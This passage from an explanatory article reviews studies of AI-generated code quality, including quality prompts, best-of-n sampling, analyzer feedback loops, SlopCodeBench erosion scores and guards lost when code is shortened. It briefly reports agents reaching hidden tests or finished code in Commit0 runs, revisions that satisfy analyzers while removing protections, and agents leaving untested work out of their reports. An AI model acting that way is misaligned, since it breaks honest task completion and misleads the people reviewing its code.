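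| One answer with a quality instruction | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Best of four with a quality instruction | 20.0 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Best of four plain answers | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Analyzer feedback loop, up to four calls | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

The quality instruction raised issue density on all four models, by 3.99 to 7.11 issues per thousand lines, and each increase was larger than the margin of error. Asking the models to plan the program first also raised issue density on all four, by 1.23 to 7.95 issues per thousand lines.

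Programs written with the quality instruction had more issues in total, as well as a higher issue density. They averaged 0.26 to 0.39 more issues each, or roughly one extra issue for every three or four programs. The totals matter because density can mislead when program length changes, and these programs were 9% to 14% longer.

The added lines can't easily explain all of this. If 1,000 lines of Opus's code grew by 10% and the original lines stayed the same, the 100 new lines would need to contain about eight issues, more than three times the usual rate. Either the new lines were unusually poor or the instruction also changed how the model wrote the rest.

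Other measures barely changed. Kadam also measured cognitive complexity and had an AI judge score each program from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability. The change in complexity was within the margin of error in 11 of 12 comparisons across the quality instruction, planning and a third method that added reference material to the prompt. The judge's scores rose by at most 0.14 points in three comparisons for the quality instruction and planning, but a second AI judge from another company did not confirm these increases.

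The increase in length fits Bohr's experiment, in which programs grew when he asked the model to improve them and shrank when he asked for minimal code. Asking for quality and asking for brevity seem to have opposite effects on code length.

### Security and speed

Kadam tested security with 119 tasks in which a program passes only if it works and resists an attack. The plain requests for these tasks don't hint at security, so the effect of adding the instruction is easier to isolate than in the maintainability tasks.

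| Model | Secure and correct, plain | With a quality instruction | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 66.0% | −8.8 | 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 43.8% | −1.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.5% | 60.9% | +11.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.3% | 46.3% | −1.0 | 8.3 |

The score fell on three models, but only the fall on Opus exceeded the margin of error, and the score on Gemma 4 31B rose by more than the Opus score fell. This is better evidence that the effect depends on the model than that quality instructions generally make code less secure.

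Some prompts written specifically for security may do better. In a separate comparison on Gemma 4 31B, Kadam found that Constitutional Spec-Driven Development, a published security method that needs only one call, raised the share of secure and correct programs from 47.9% to 57.1%. But this was also the one model that became more secure with a general quality instruction, so other models may not respond as well.

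In earlier studies in Kadam's review, some security prompts changed which kinds of weakness appeared instead of reducing them, or replaced severe weaknesses with milder ones. A plain count of weaknesses would miss the second outcome, which is an improvement. In another test, general security advice often stopped the code from compiling and did not prevent vulnerabilities.

The quality instruction didn't make code faster either. On a test that counts the processor instructions a program needs, all four models scored 0.2 to 5.7 points lower with the instruction (higher is better). The larger drops, for gpt-oss and Gemma 4 31B, exceeded the margin of error.

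### Four calls, and an apparent improvement

In another test, the model answered the improved prompt four times and the ranking rule kept the best answer. That answer was clearly better on maintainability than a single answer to the plain prompt in six of 16 comparisons, and clearly worse in one. This comparison alone can't show that the quality instruction helped, because the gain could have come from choosing the best of four answers.

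The best of four answers written without the quality instruction was better still, so the apparent improvement came from sampling and ranking, and the instruction reduced it. Against that baseline, the instruction was clearly worse in 13 of 16 maintainability comparisons and clearly better in none. On security, it was clearly worse in 12 of 16. Even after ranking, code written with the instruction had 4.7 to 7.8 more issues per thousand lines than code written without it, about the same difference as with one call.

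The ranking rule and SonarQube partly rely on the same analyzers, which could favor best-of-n, so Kadam puts more weight on four measures that the rule doesn't use: cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two security tests that run the code. On these measures, the best of four plain answers matched or beat the quality instruction in all 16 comparisons and self-criticism in 15 of 16. It matched or beat planning, a second model acting as reviewer, and added reference material in 13 of 16 each.

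Kadam also generated the open models' plain samples at a higher randomness setting than the quality-prompt samples, which gave the ranking rule a more varied set of candidates. The conclusions did not change when Kadam repeated the plain sampling at the lower setting.

The programs that best-of-n kept were also 2% to 13% shorter than single plain answers, although nobody had asked for shorter code. Choosing the program with the fewest findings probably favors short ones, since every additional line can break a rule.

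This preference may also explain why best-of-n can lower the pass rate on hidden tests. On HumanEval+, a standard set of programming exercises, Gemma 4 31B's rate was 96.1% with one plain answer and 90.9% with the best of 16. The other Gemma model's rate fell from 89.2% to 85.5%. The example tests in a request don't cover everything, so among the programs that pass them, the one with the fewest findings could lack code for an unusual case. Kadam attributes the loss more generally to an imperfect ranking rule.

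Kadam also tested 66 more sophisticated published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. On average scores, 51 beat a single plain answer in everything they targeted. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one was clearly better on its main measure, when about two would be expected by chance. Another 22 were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference.

### Feeding an analyzer's findings back

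Instead of asking for good code in general, a programmer can tell the model exactly what an analyzer found. Kadam's analyzer feedback loop works as follows:

1. The model writes a program.
2. Three analyzers inspect it, and the model receives up to three of their findings, with security problems first.
3. The model revises the program.
4. The loop keeps the revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings than before.
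5. The process repeats until the analyzers have nothing left to report or the calls run out.

With up to four calls, the loop cut maintainability issues per thousand lines by 61% to 64% compared with one plain answer, and security issues by about as much. It left roughly half as many maintainability issues as best-of-n, even though it often stopped before using all its calls.

The judge was less impressed:

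| Judge's score out of 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Analyzer feedback loop | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| Best of four plain answers | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |

The loop's code scored below best-of-n's on all four models, and the second judge gave it clearly lower scores on three. It still scored about 0.2 points higher than a single plain answer on three models. This improvement is modest, though it looks dramatic when measured with the analyzer.

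The security results show a similar gap. On the Stack Overflow requests, the share of Opus's programs with a reported security issue fell from 43% to 14%. On the 119 tasks with real attacks, the share of secure and correct programs rose only from 75% to 80%, which is within the margin of error. The tasks differ, so the two changes aren't directly comparable, but the other three models had the same pattern.

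Kadam's review includes more serious cases of concealment than these. In a test of an earlier tool that revised code to satisfy an analyzer, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that the analyzer had passed. In another experiment, adding a static analyzer as a gate raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyzer's rules didn't detect when a revision removed a protection.

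### Correctness on new problems

Whether these methods make code less correct depends on the test used. On HumanEval+, the analyzer loop lowered the share of working programs by 5 to 10 percentage points for three of the four models, compared with one plain answer, even though it checked every revision against the example tests. For gpt-oss, the weakest of the four on this test, it raised the share by 3.6 points.

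HumanEval+ is old, so its problems are probably in the models' training data. Kadam therefore also used 155 problems from programming contests held after July 1, 2026, when all four models had already been trained.

| Contest problems solved | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 69.8% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| Best of four with a quality instruction | 68.7% | 22.1% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
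| Analyzer feedback loop | 72.2% | 22.7% | 28.5% | 22.3% |
| Best of four plain answers | 68.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% | 24.1% |

On every model, all the methods scored within the margin of error of a single plain answer. That margin is about 6 points, so the methods could still have caused smaller gains or losses, but a loss as large as Gemma 4 31B's 10 points on HumanEval+ should have been visible.

The older test may exaggerate the harm for two reasons. If a model has memorized a correct solution, revising it can only make it worse. A model that already solves 96% of the problems also has far more room to get worse than to improve. The contest results are consistent with both explanations.

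On 113 larger tasks set in real software projects, Opus, the strongest model, completed 75% with one plain run, but 66% to 68% when it planned first, criticized its own work, used the analyzer loop or received reference material. With the quality instruction it completed 72%, and the difference from the plain run was within the margin of error. None of the other three models had a clear loss on these tasks, which came out about a month after Opus's training data ended.

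### How far to trust the result

The most important limitation is that every prompt in the maintainability tasks, including the plain one, already stated a specific requirement, such as a naming style, a length or a number of modules. The experiment shows that adding general words about quality to such a request did nothing useful, but it can't show what they would do for someone who had asked only for a program that works.

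The instruction also asked for quality, not brevity, so we can't tell from the result how "write less code" affects defects. The single-call comparison covers only four models. Kadam tested nine others with four calls, and for each, the best of four answers without a quality instruction again had fewer maintainability issues than the best of four with one.

Analyzers and AI judges are imperfect measures of quality, but here both largely agreed with a human's ratings. Kadam rated 440 programs without seeing the automated scores, and programs with more issues generally got lower ratings (rank correlation −0.81). The judge's scores correlated with Kadam's ratings about as strongly. AI judges have done much worse in other studies. In one, their readability scores for Python were practically unrelated to people's ratings.

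Differences between methods were also smaller in the human ratings than in the analyzer results. Kadam and a second engineer rated the code out of 5. In their combined ratings, code written with the quality instruction scored 0.19 points lower than best-of-n code, and code from the analyzer loop scored 0.14 points lower. Both gaps are within the margin of error of 0.26. An extra issue in every third program may be real but too minor for most readers to notice.

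Some other choices could have affected the results. The maintainability scores include programs that don't work, so a short, broken program could score well. The budgets match the number of calls, not tokens, and the number of tokens Opus uses for reasoning isn't disclosed. Kadam is the sole author, and the other raters were colleagues at the same company.

### Two studies that found cleaner code

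Two earlier studies found that prompts did make code cleaner. In *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dong (2025) had three open models solve 378 tasks with five kinds of prompt, then used two analyzers to check the resulting 5,670 programs for code smells. With the plain prompt, 52% to 78% of programs had at least one smell, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

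Simple prompts that stated constraints reduced the density of code smells by 7% to 15%. In one example, a quality-focused prompt led a model to replace outdated functions and remove unused variables.

Repeated self-correction, in which the model criticizes its own program and then rewrites it, made the code worse. In one case, the model added a missing time limit but surrounded it with needless code. In another, it tried to make a program look more modular by using an undefined constant, SPEC_VERSION_V1.

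Kadam's review describes a similar failure in a study that asked GPT-4o to keep improving ten secure programs. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. But in Kadam's own experiment with newer models, self-criticism reduced issue density slightly compared with one plain answer, and best-of-n reduced it much more.

The second contrary result comes from *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024), which introduced a set of prompts called CodePromptEval. One prompt gave the model the persona of a developer who follows best practices for maintainability. According to Kadam's summary, this produced fewer code smells and lower complexity, but slightly fewer correct programs.

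Giving the model example solutions, or the exact name and inputs of the function it should write, had the opposite effect. These additions raised correctness the most but also added code smells. The persona's result is therefore more a trade-off than an improvement, and some programs may have been cleaner because they left something out.

These results most likely differ from Kadam's because of Dong's plain comparison prompt. Dong compared the quality-focused prompt with one that contained only the task, so only the quality-focused prompt mentioned quality. In Kadam's maintainability tests, the model had already received a specific requirement. A first mention of quality could help even if a second one only encourages the model to add more code.

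The choice of analyzer could also matter. Both earlier studies used Pylint, which checks Python code, while Kadam's single-call result relies on SonarQube, which has different rules. When Kadam used Pylint to compare the 66 published techniques, 13 of the 15 aimed at readability or maintainability scored better than a single plain answer. But many of those techniques used several calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

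Older and smaller models may also have more to gain. Undefined variables were among the most common faults Dong found, and a reminder to write careful code might prevent some of them. Others were probably false alarms, because the analyzer couldn't see the rest of the project. In Kadam's experiment, weaker models generally gained more in absolute terms, partly because their code started with more issues. But the quality instruction alone didn't help weaker models more. With one call, it raised issue density by similar amounts on gpt-oss (4.0) and Opus (5.2).

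The instructions were also worded differently. Dong's successful prompts set constraints, while Kadam's instruction named the quality to improve. A constraint such as "leave no unused variables" gives the model something definite to check, whereas "make the code maintainable" doesn't specify what to add. Many constraints are hard to meet together, though. In a 2024 study included in Kadam's review, almost no model could write correct code that also met five requirements at once.

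## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code

Most of the experiments so far judged code once, right after the model wrote it. Real programs keep changing, and a design that suits the first version can make the fifth hard to write. *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark from three American universities, tests this by having coding agents write a program and then extend it several times.

### Thirty-six programs, 196 checkpoints

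The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its design again by reading the code.

In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints, which it could avoid by keeping that logic in one place.

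The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organize it, and hidden tests check the result. A checkpoint counts as fully correct only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. The researchers also report how often a program passes the core tests, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows.

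None of the 15 models in the original study completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, got 14.8% of checkpoints fully correct and passed the core tests at 66.8% of them. These scores are low partly because the researchers removed any problem that a leading agent could solve in one attempt.

### How the benchmark measures verbosity and erosion

The verbosity score is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

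$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or repeat other code}}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as variables that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in large, tangled functions. Each function $f$ has a "mass" that depends on its cyclomatic complexity $C_f$ and its number of lines $n_f$:

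$$m_f = C_f\sqrt{n_f}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,C_f>10} m_f}{\sum_f m_f}$$

Suppose a search tool has three small functions, and the agent adds support for new languages by putting more branches into the third.

| Function | Complexity before | Lines before | Mass before | Complexity after | Lines after | Mass after |
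|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Check the rules | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Find matches | 5 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 64 | 96 |
| Total | | | 50 | | | 121 |

Erosion starts at 0, because no function has a complexity above 10. Afterward it is 96/121, or 0.79.

The score changes abruptly at the cutoff. If the third function had 64 lines but a complexity of only 10, erosion would still be 0. One more branch would raise it to 0.78. The agent could also bring erosion back to 0 by splitting the function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, without removing any branches. Such a split may make the code easier to read, but it doesn't simplify how the program works.

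### What several extensions did to the code

A trajectory is one agent's whole series of versions for one problem. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural, since the programs were doing more, but the average complexity of the most complex function in each program also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

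In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read command-line options in six lines, using Python's standard tool. By the last version, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, instead of writing one helper function for all of them.

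Most of the growth in verbosity came from code duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Giving the agent a list of bad habits to avoid may therefore do little to slow the growth, unless the instructions also include reusing existing code.

The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Messy code may have contributed to both changes, but later requirements may also be harder, and a larger program takes longer to read. No agent in the study received a clean version of the program to extend, so the results can't separate these causes.

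The benchmark's data don't suggest that erosion causes failures, since erosion had almost no correlation (−0.018) with the pass rate at the next checkpoint. The number of lines was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.212 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.502 with its cost. These correlations may partly reflect difficulty, because harder problems need longer programs.

### Compared with human projects

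The researchers calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
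| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded. A project's popularity made little difference. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Transformers, a widely used library of AI models. Its high score comes largely from keeping a separate implementation for each family of models, which may be a reasonable choice for that library.

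The difference in the rate of decline is harder to interpret. A step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is all the changes between two sampled commits, which might be a small correction or months of work. The programs also differ, since the agents wrote new tools and services while many of the human projects are large, mature libraries. In a small program, one overgrown function can account for most of the erosion score. The sevenfold gap in the growth of verbosity is therefore much less reliable than the gap in the average level.

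Human code also usually gets more verbose over time. The agents' more distinctive problem is that they keep adding branches to already complicated functions.

### A prompt against slop

The researchers then tested two prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to keep its code clean and avoid "god functions", meaning functions that do everything. It listed eight habits to minimize, including unusual defensive checks, single-use variables, heavy nesting and comments that a human wouldn't write. The "plan-first" prompt had the same list of habits but not the ban on god functions. It told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and tidy it up. The agent received its prompt again at every checkpoint.

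| Model | Prompt | Fully correct | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
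| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt made the code much cleaner by both measures. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Some of this improvement may be limited to the faults that the scores measure, because the prompt names several of them. Its ban on god functions is close to a request for low erosion, which could explain why it reduced erosion more than the plan-first prompt did.

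The effect on correctness is less certain. GPT-5.5's fully correct checkpoints dropped from 29 (14.8%) to 18 (9.2%). If the checkpoints were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. They aren't independent, since one bug can spoil several in a row, so the evidence is weaker than the number of checkpoints suggests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) concludes that the counts reported for SlopCodeBench can't distinguish between any two of the benchmark's top five models.

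GPT-5.3-Codex had the same share of fully correct checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt as without it, but passed the core tests less often. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, got five checkpoints fully correct with the prompt and four without it. A small loss of correctness seems likely for some models, but one run for each combination of model and prompt is too few to show how large it is.

The anti-slop prompt also raised the cost per checkpoint by 11% to 25%, so cleaner code was not cheaper to write.

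### A lower start or a slower decline

A prompt can help in two ways. It can make the first version cleaner, or it can make the code deteriorate more slowly as the agent extends it. If erosion rises by a fixed amount $s$ at each step, its value at checkpoint $k$ is

$$E_k = E_1 + s(k-1)$$

The averages in the table don't separate a cleaner first version (lower $E_1$) from a slower decline (smaller $s$), so the researchers also tracked the scores from the first checkpoint to the last. In most cases the prompts lowered the starting level, but the code then got worse at about the same rate as without them.

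Starting with less erosion can still help a lot. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion was 0.28 lower on average. At the agents' typical rate of 0.0264 per checkpoint, it would take more than ten further checkpoints to lose that advantage, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. The prompt may therefore be enough for a small tool that will change a few times, but it would only delay the problem in a program that will change for years.

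The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code was cleaner at the end than at the start when it was given the anti-slop prompt. This could be a chance result from a single run, but it suggests decline isn't inevitable. Bohr's programs also stayed much shorter after he asked for improvements, though he tried only one round.

A prompt's effect may also depend on the code the agent starts from. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on two program designs, using eleven measures of structure, and found that the size of the prompt's effect differed between the designs. A prompt that works well on a new project may therefore work less well on an old one.

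### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, included several newer models by November 2026. The table shows some of them next to GPT-5.5.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
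| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GLM-5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 | $1.86 |

Verbosity has fallen a good deal. At its highest setting here, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.16, slightly below the human average of 0.19. The leaderboard describes a larger set of rules than the original study, but more rules should flag more lines, so the larger set is unlikely to explain the drop.

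Erosion has not improved in the same way. Every newer model in the table is still well above the human average of 0.34, and none comes close to the 0.21 that GPT-5.5 reached with the anti-slop prompt. The best models now write fewer wasteful lines but still concentrate complexity in a few functions. The share of fully correct checkpoints has barely risen either, from 14.8% to 16.3%, a difference of three checkpoints.

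More reasoning effort seems to produce cleaner code. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at the lower effort setting to 0.50 at the higher one, but the cost roughly quadrupled and slightly fewer checkpoints were fully correct. On the three older models, the anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by more than that and raised the cost by at most 25%.

These comparisons are uncertain because Snorkel AI's leaderboard doesn't label which prompt each run used. Some of the older rows match the anti-slop and plan-first runs, so a newer model's score may not come from the plain prompt. The leaderboard also doesn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and has no labeled test of whether the anti-slop prompt still helps.

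Kadam found a much stronger link between capability and clean code. Across 13 current models, erosion on SlopCodeBench correlated at −0.97 with success on larger tasks in real software projects. But Kadam's sample includes three small open models that did very badly on those tasks, and a wide range of ability makes a strong correlation more likely. The order is less clear among the leading models. GPT-6 Sol scores 0.75 to 0.79 for erosion on the leaderboard, far worse than the older GPT-5.5.

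### Feedback after every change

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested a system that alerts the agent when it has broken a rule, which an instruction at the start of a checkpoint doesn't do. Whenever the agent changes code, a program measures the changed functions and adds a short message before the agent's next action. The message lists each function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and includes a request to bring it down to 6 or less. This resembles Kadam's analyzer feedback loop, except that the feedback arrives while the agent is still working on a larger program.

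Frequent messages could change an agent's behavior even without measurements, so the experiment had five conditions:

- **No message.**
- **Reminder only:** general advice to simplify nested code, move separate jobs into named helper functions and combine repeated branches, while keeping the program correct.
- **Complexity:** the same advice with the list of overly complex functions.
- **Coverage:** the same advice with a list of changed lines that the agent's own tests never ran.
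- **Both lists,** with the same advice.

Chapados and colleagues ran all five conditions on four models, using 35 of SlopCodeBench's problems with two runs each. The table shows erosion at the final checkpoint. The last column shows how much the complexity list changed the share of hidden tests passed, in percentage points.

| Model | Change from the reminder alone | Erosion with the reminder | Further change from the complexity list | Effect on hidden tests |
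|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 | +1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.0 |

Repeating the advice helped every model, and for Haiku it was nearly enough. The other three still had a lot of erosion until they received the list of complexity measurements. With that list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint on all four models. Unlike most of the prompts in the original study, this feedback both improved the first version and prevented the decline.

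The agents revisited 87% to 94% of the functions on the list, and 94% to 97% of those ended up within the limit. When the agents had only the reminder, 4% to 18% of the overly complex functions they edited ended up within the limit.

The comparison with a one-time instruction is indirect because the experiment didn't test giving the agent the advice only once, and its models differ from those in the prompt experiment. The reminder also didn't include the limit of 6, so some of the benefit might come from giving the agent a definite target, which an ordinary instruction could do without any measuring. Chapados and colleagues suggest testing this but didn't do so.

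### Simpler code, but not more correct

The complexity list had no detectable effect on correctness. The share of hidden tests passed rose by 0.3 points on average across the four models. The range was −1.2 to +1.8, which rules out a large average loss. With the reminder, these models passed about 67% to 78% of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint. The leaderboard's 16% is not comparable because it counts only checkpoints where the program passed every test.

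Using both lists was riskier. The average change was −1.7 points, with a range of −3.6 to +0.1, and in another analysis the odds of passing a test were 18% lower. Counting missing results as zero increased the loss to 4.0 points, which was statistically significant. The coverage list alone made erosion worse on three of the four models. It was also slow because the agent's tests had to be rerun after each change. In the runs where this was measured, the reruns took 33% to 44% as long as the model's own running time. The complexity list alone looks like the better choice.

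The results were similar on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild 25 Python libraries from their specifications. The complexity list reduced erosion for all four models and had no detectable effect on correctness. The researchers excluded 36 Commit0 runs because the agents had gained access to hidden tests or finished code. On SWE-EVO, where agents update existing projects, the reduction was much smaller and statistically clear for only two models. An agent that changes a small part of a large project can't do much to reduce erosion in the rest.

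Most of the drop in erosion came from splitting large functions, as in the invented search tool. Chapados and colleagues checked this by recalculating erosion with every function called from only one place counted as part of its caller. On SlopCodeBench, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. The near-zero scores therefore exaggerate how much simpler the programs became.

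The feedback did remove some complexity. Compared with the reminder alone, it reduced the total number of branches by 14% to 16% on those three models and made the programs 3% to 7% shorter, although nobody had asked for shorter code. Splitting can also be useful if the new functions have clear purposes. The researchers looked at the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately.

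Chapados and colleagues expected simpler code to reduce agents' later mistakes, and they offer two reasons why it didn't. Many failures come from misreading the specification or missing an unusual case, which can happen even in very simple code. The programs may also be too small for complexity to matter much. This is plausible, since the agent Trivedi and Schmitt tested also did about equally well in clean and messy code. Testing whether the extra work caused by messy code eventually leads to errors would require a much longer series of changes.

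## Defects that shorter output can hide

The agents that Chapados and colleagues tested wrote simpler code that was no more correct. This is harmless if people check the code as carefully as before, but they may check clean-looking code less, and the cleanup may remove something the program needs. An agent told to be concise might delete a necessary guard along with useless ones, suppress an error instead of reporting it, leave a fault that the analyzer has no rule to detect, or omit from its report what it didn't test. There is evidence that each of these problems occurs, but much less that asking for brevity makes them more common.

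### Three versions of one function

Here is an invented example. A shop's website receives the quantity a customer wants as text, and a Python function turns it into a number:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    """Read an order quantity."""
    cleaned = text.strip()
    if cleaned == "":
        raise ValueError("Invalid quantity")
    quantity = int(cleaned)
    if not isinstance(quantity, int):
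        raise ValueError("Invalid quantity")
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("Invalid quantity")
    result = quantity
    return result
```

Each `raise` line stops the function and reports an error. The first two checks are useless, apart from the wording of their error messages, because Python's `int`, which converts text to a whole number, already raises an error when the text is blank and otherwise always returns a whole number. The check for quantities below 1 is necessary because `int` accepts "-5".

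An agent told to write as little code as possible might drop all three checks:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    return quantity
```

It could also drop only the useless ones:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    quantity = int(text)
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("Invalid quantity")
    return quantity
```

| | 12 lines | 3 lines | 5 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
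| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| "3" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Blank text | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "three" | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "-5" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The three-line version is the best by length and complexity, and it passes the ordinary tests in the first three rows of inputs. But it accepts an order for −5 items, which at $20 each would total −$100. An analyzer probably wouldn't flag this, because its rules cover Python, not valid order quantities.

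The five-line version is nearly as short. To write it, an agent has to know which inputs `int` rejects and which quantities make sense, and a request for fewer lines doesn't provide that information.

### Guards deleted with the clutter

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from an experiment. After a request to "simplify the code", a model deleted a function that validated users' input before it reached a database. Two analyzers, Semgrep and CodeQL, reported no new vulnerabilities. The program still used parameterized queries, which keep users' input separate from the database commands, so the deleted function had been a second line of defense.

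This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem. The other direct evidence is also slight. In Ponytail's safety test, code written under a one-liner prompt lacked a guard, and 12 programs written with Ponytail had lower robustness scores.

Models can also remove guards when a request doesn't mention brevity. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure C and Java programs. They repeated each of four kinds of request for ten rounds, and no human corrected the code between rounds.

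| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |

The 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities that Kadam cites comes from this experiment. The programs had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so the rise is presumably relative to an early revision.

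Some of the damage came from deleting protections. In the first round of requests for speed, GPT-4o removed a memory function's bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. In the second round of requests to make a database program better, it simplified the code that built the queries and removed their parameterization. Other damage came from added code, such as a password recovery feature that disclosed private information. The experiment therefore shows that repeated revision by this older model was risky, but not that shortening code is especially risky.

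When code written under a brevity instruction lacks a guard, the model might have omitted it without the instruction too. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) reports that an average of 43.1% of generated code was less robust than human-written code for the same task, with missing checks for empty or special values among the typical faults. Blaming the instruction for a missing guard therefore requires evidence that the model would otherwise have included it.

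Ordinary tests often can't detect when an agent shortens code by deleting an error check. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the tests for merged pull requests from five coding agents. The tests never executed 82% of the new Python statements that raise an error, or 67.5% of those in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 80 statements. If no test triggers an error, an agent can delete the check that raises it and every test will still pass.

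### Errors swallowed instead of reported

A program swallows an error when it catches the error and continues without reporting it. For example, the quantity function could catch the error from `int` and return 1. A customer who typed "ten" would then receive one item, and neither the customer nor the shop would see a warning.

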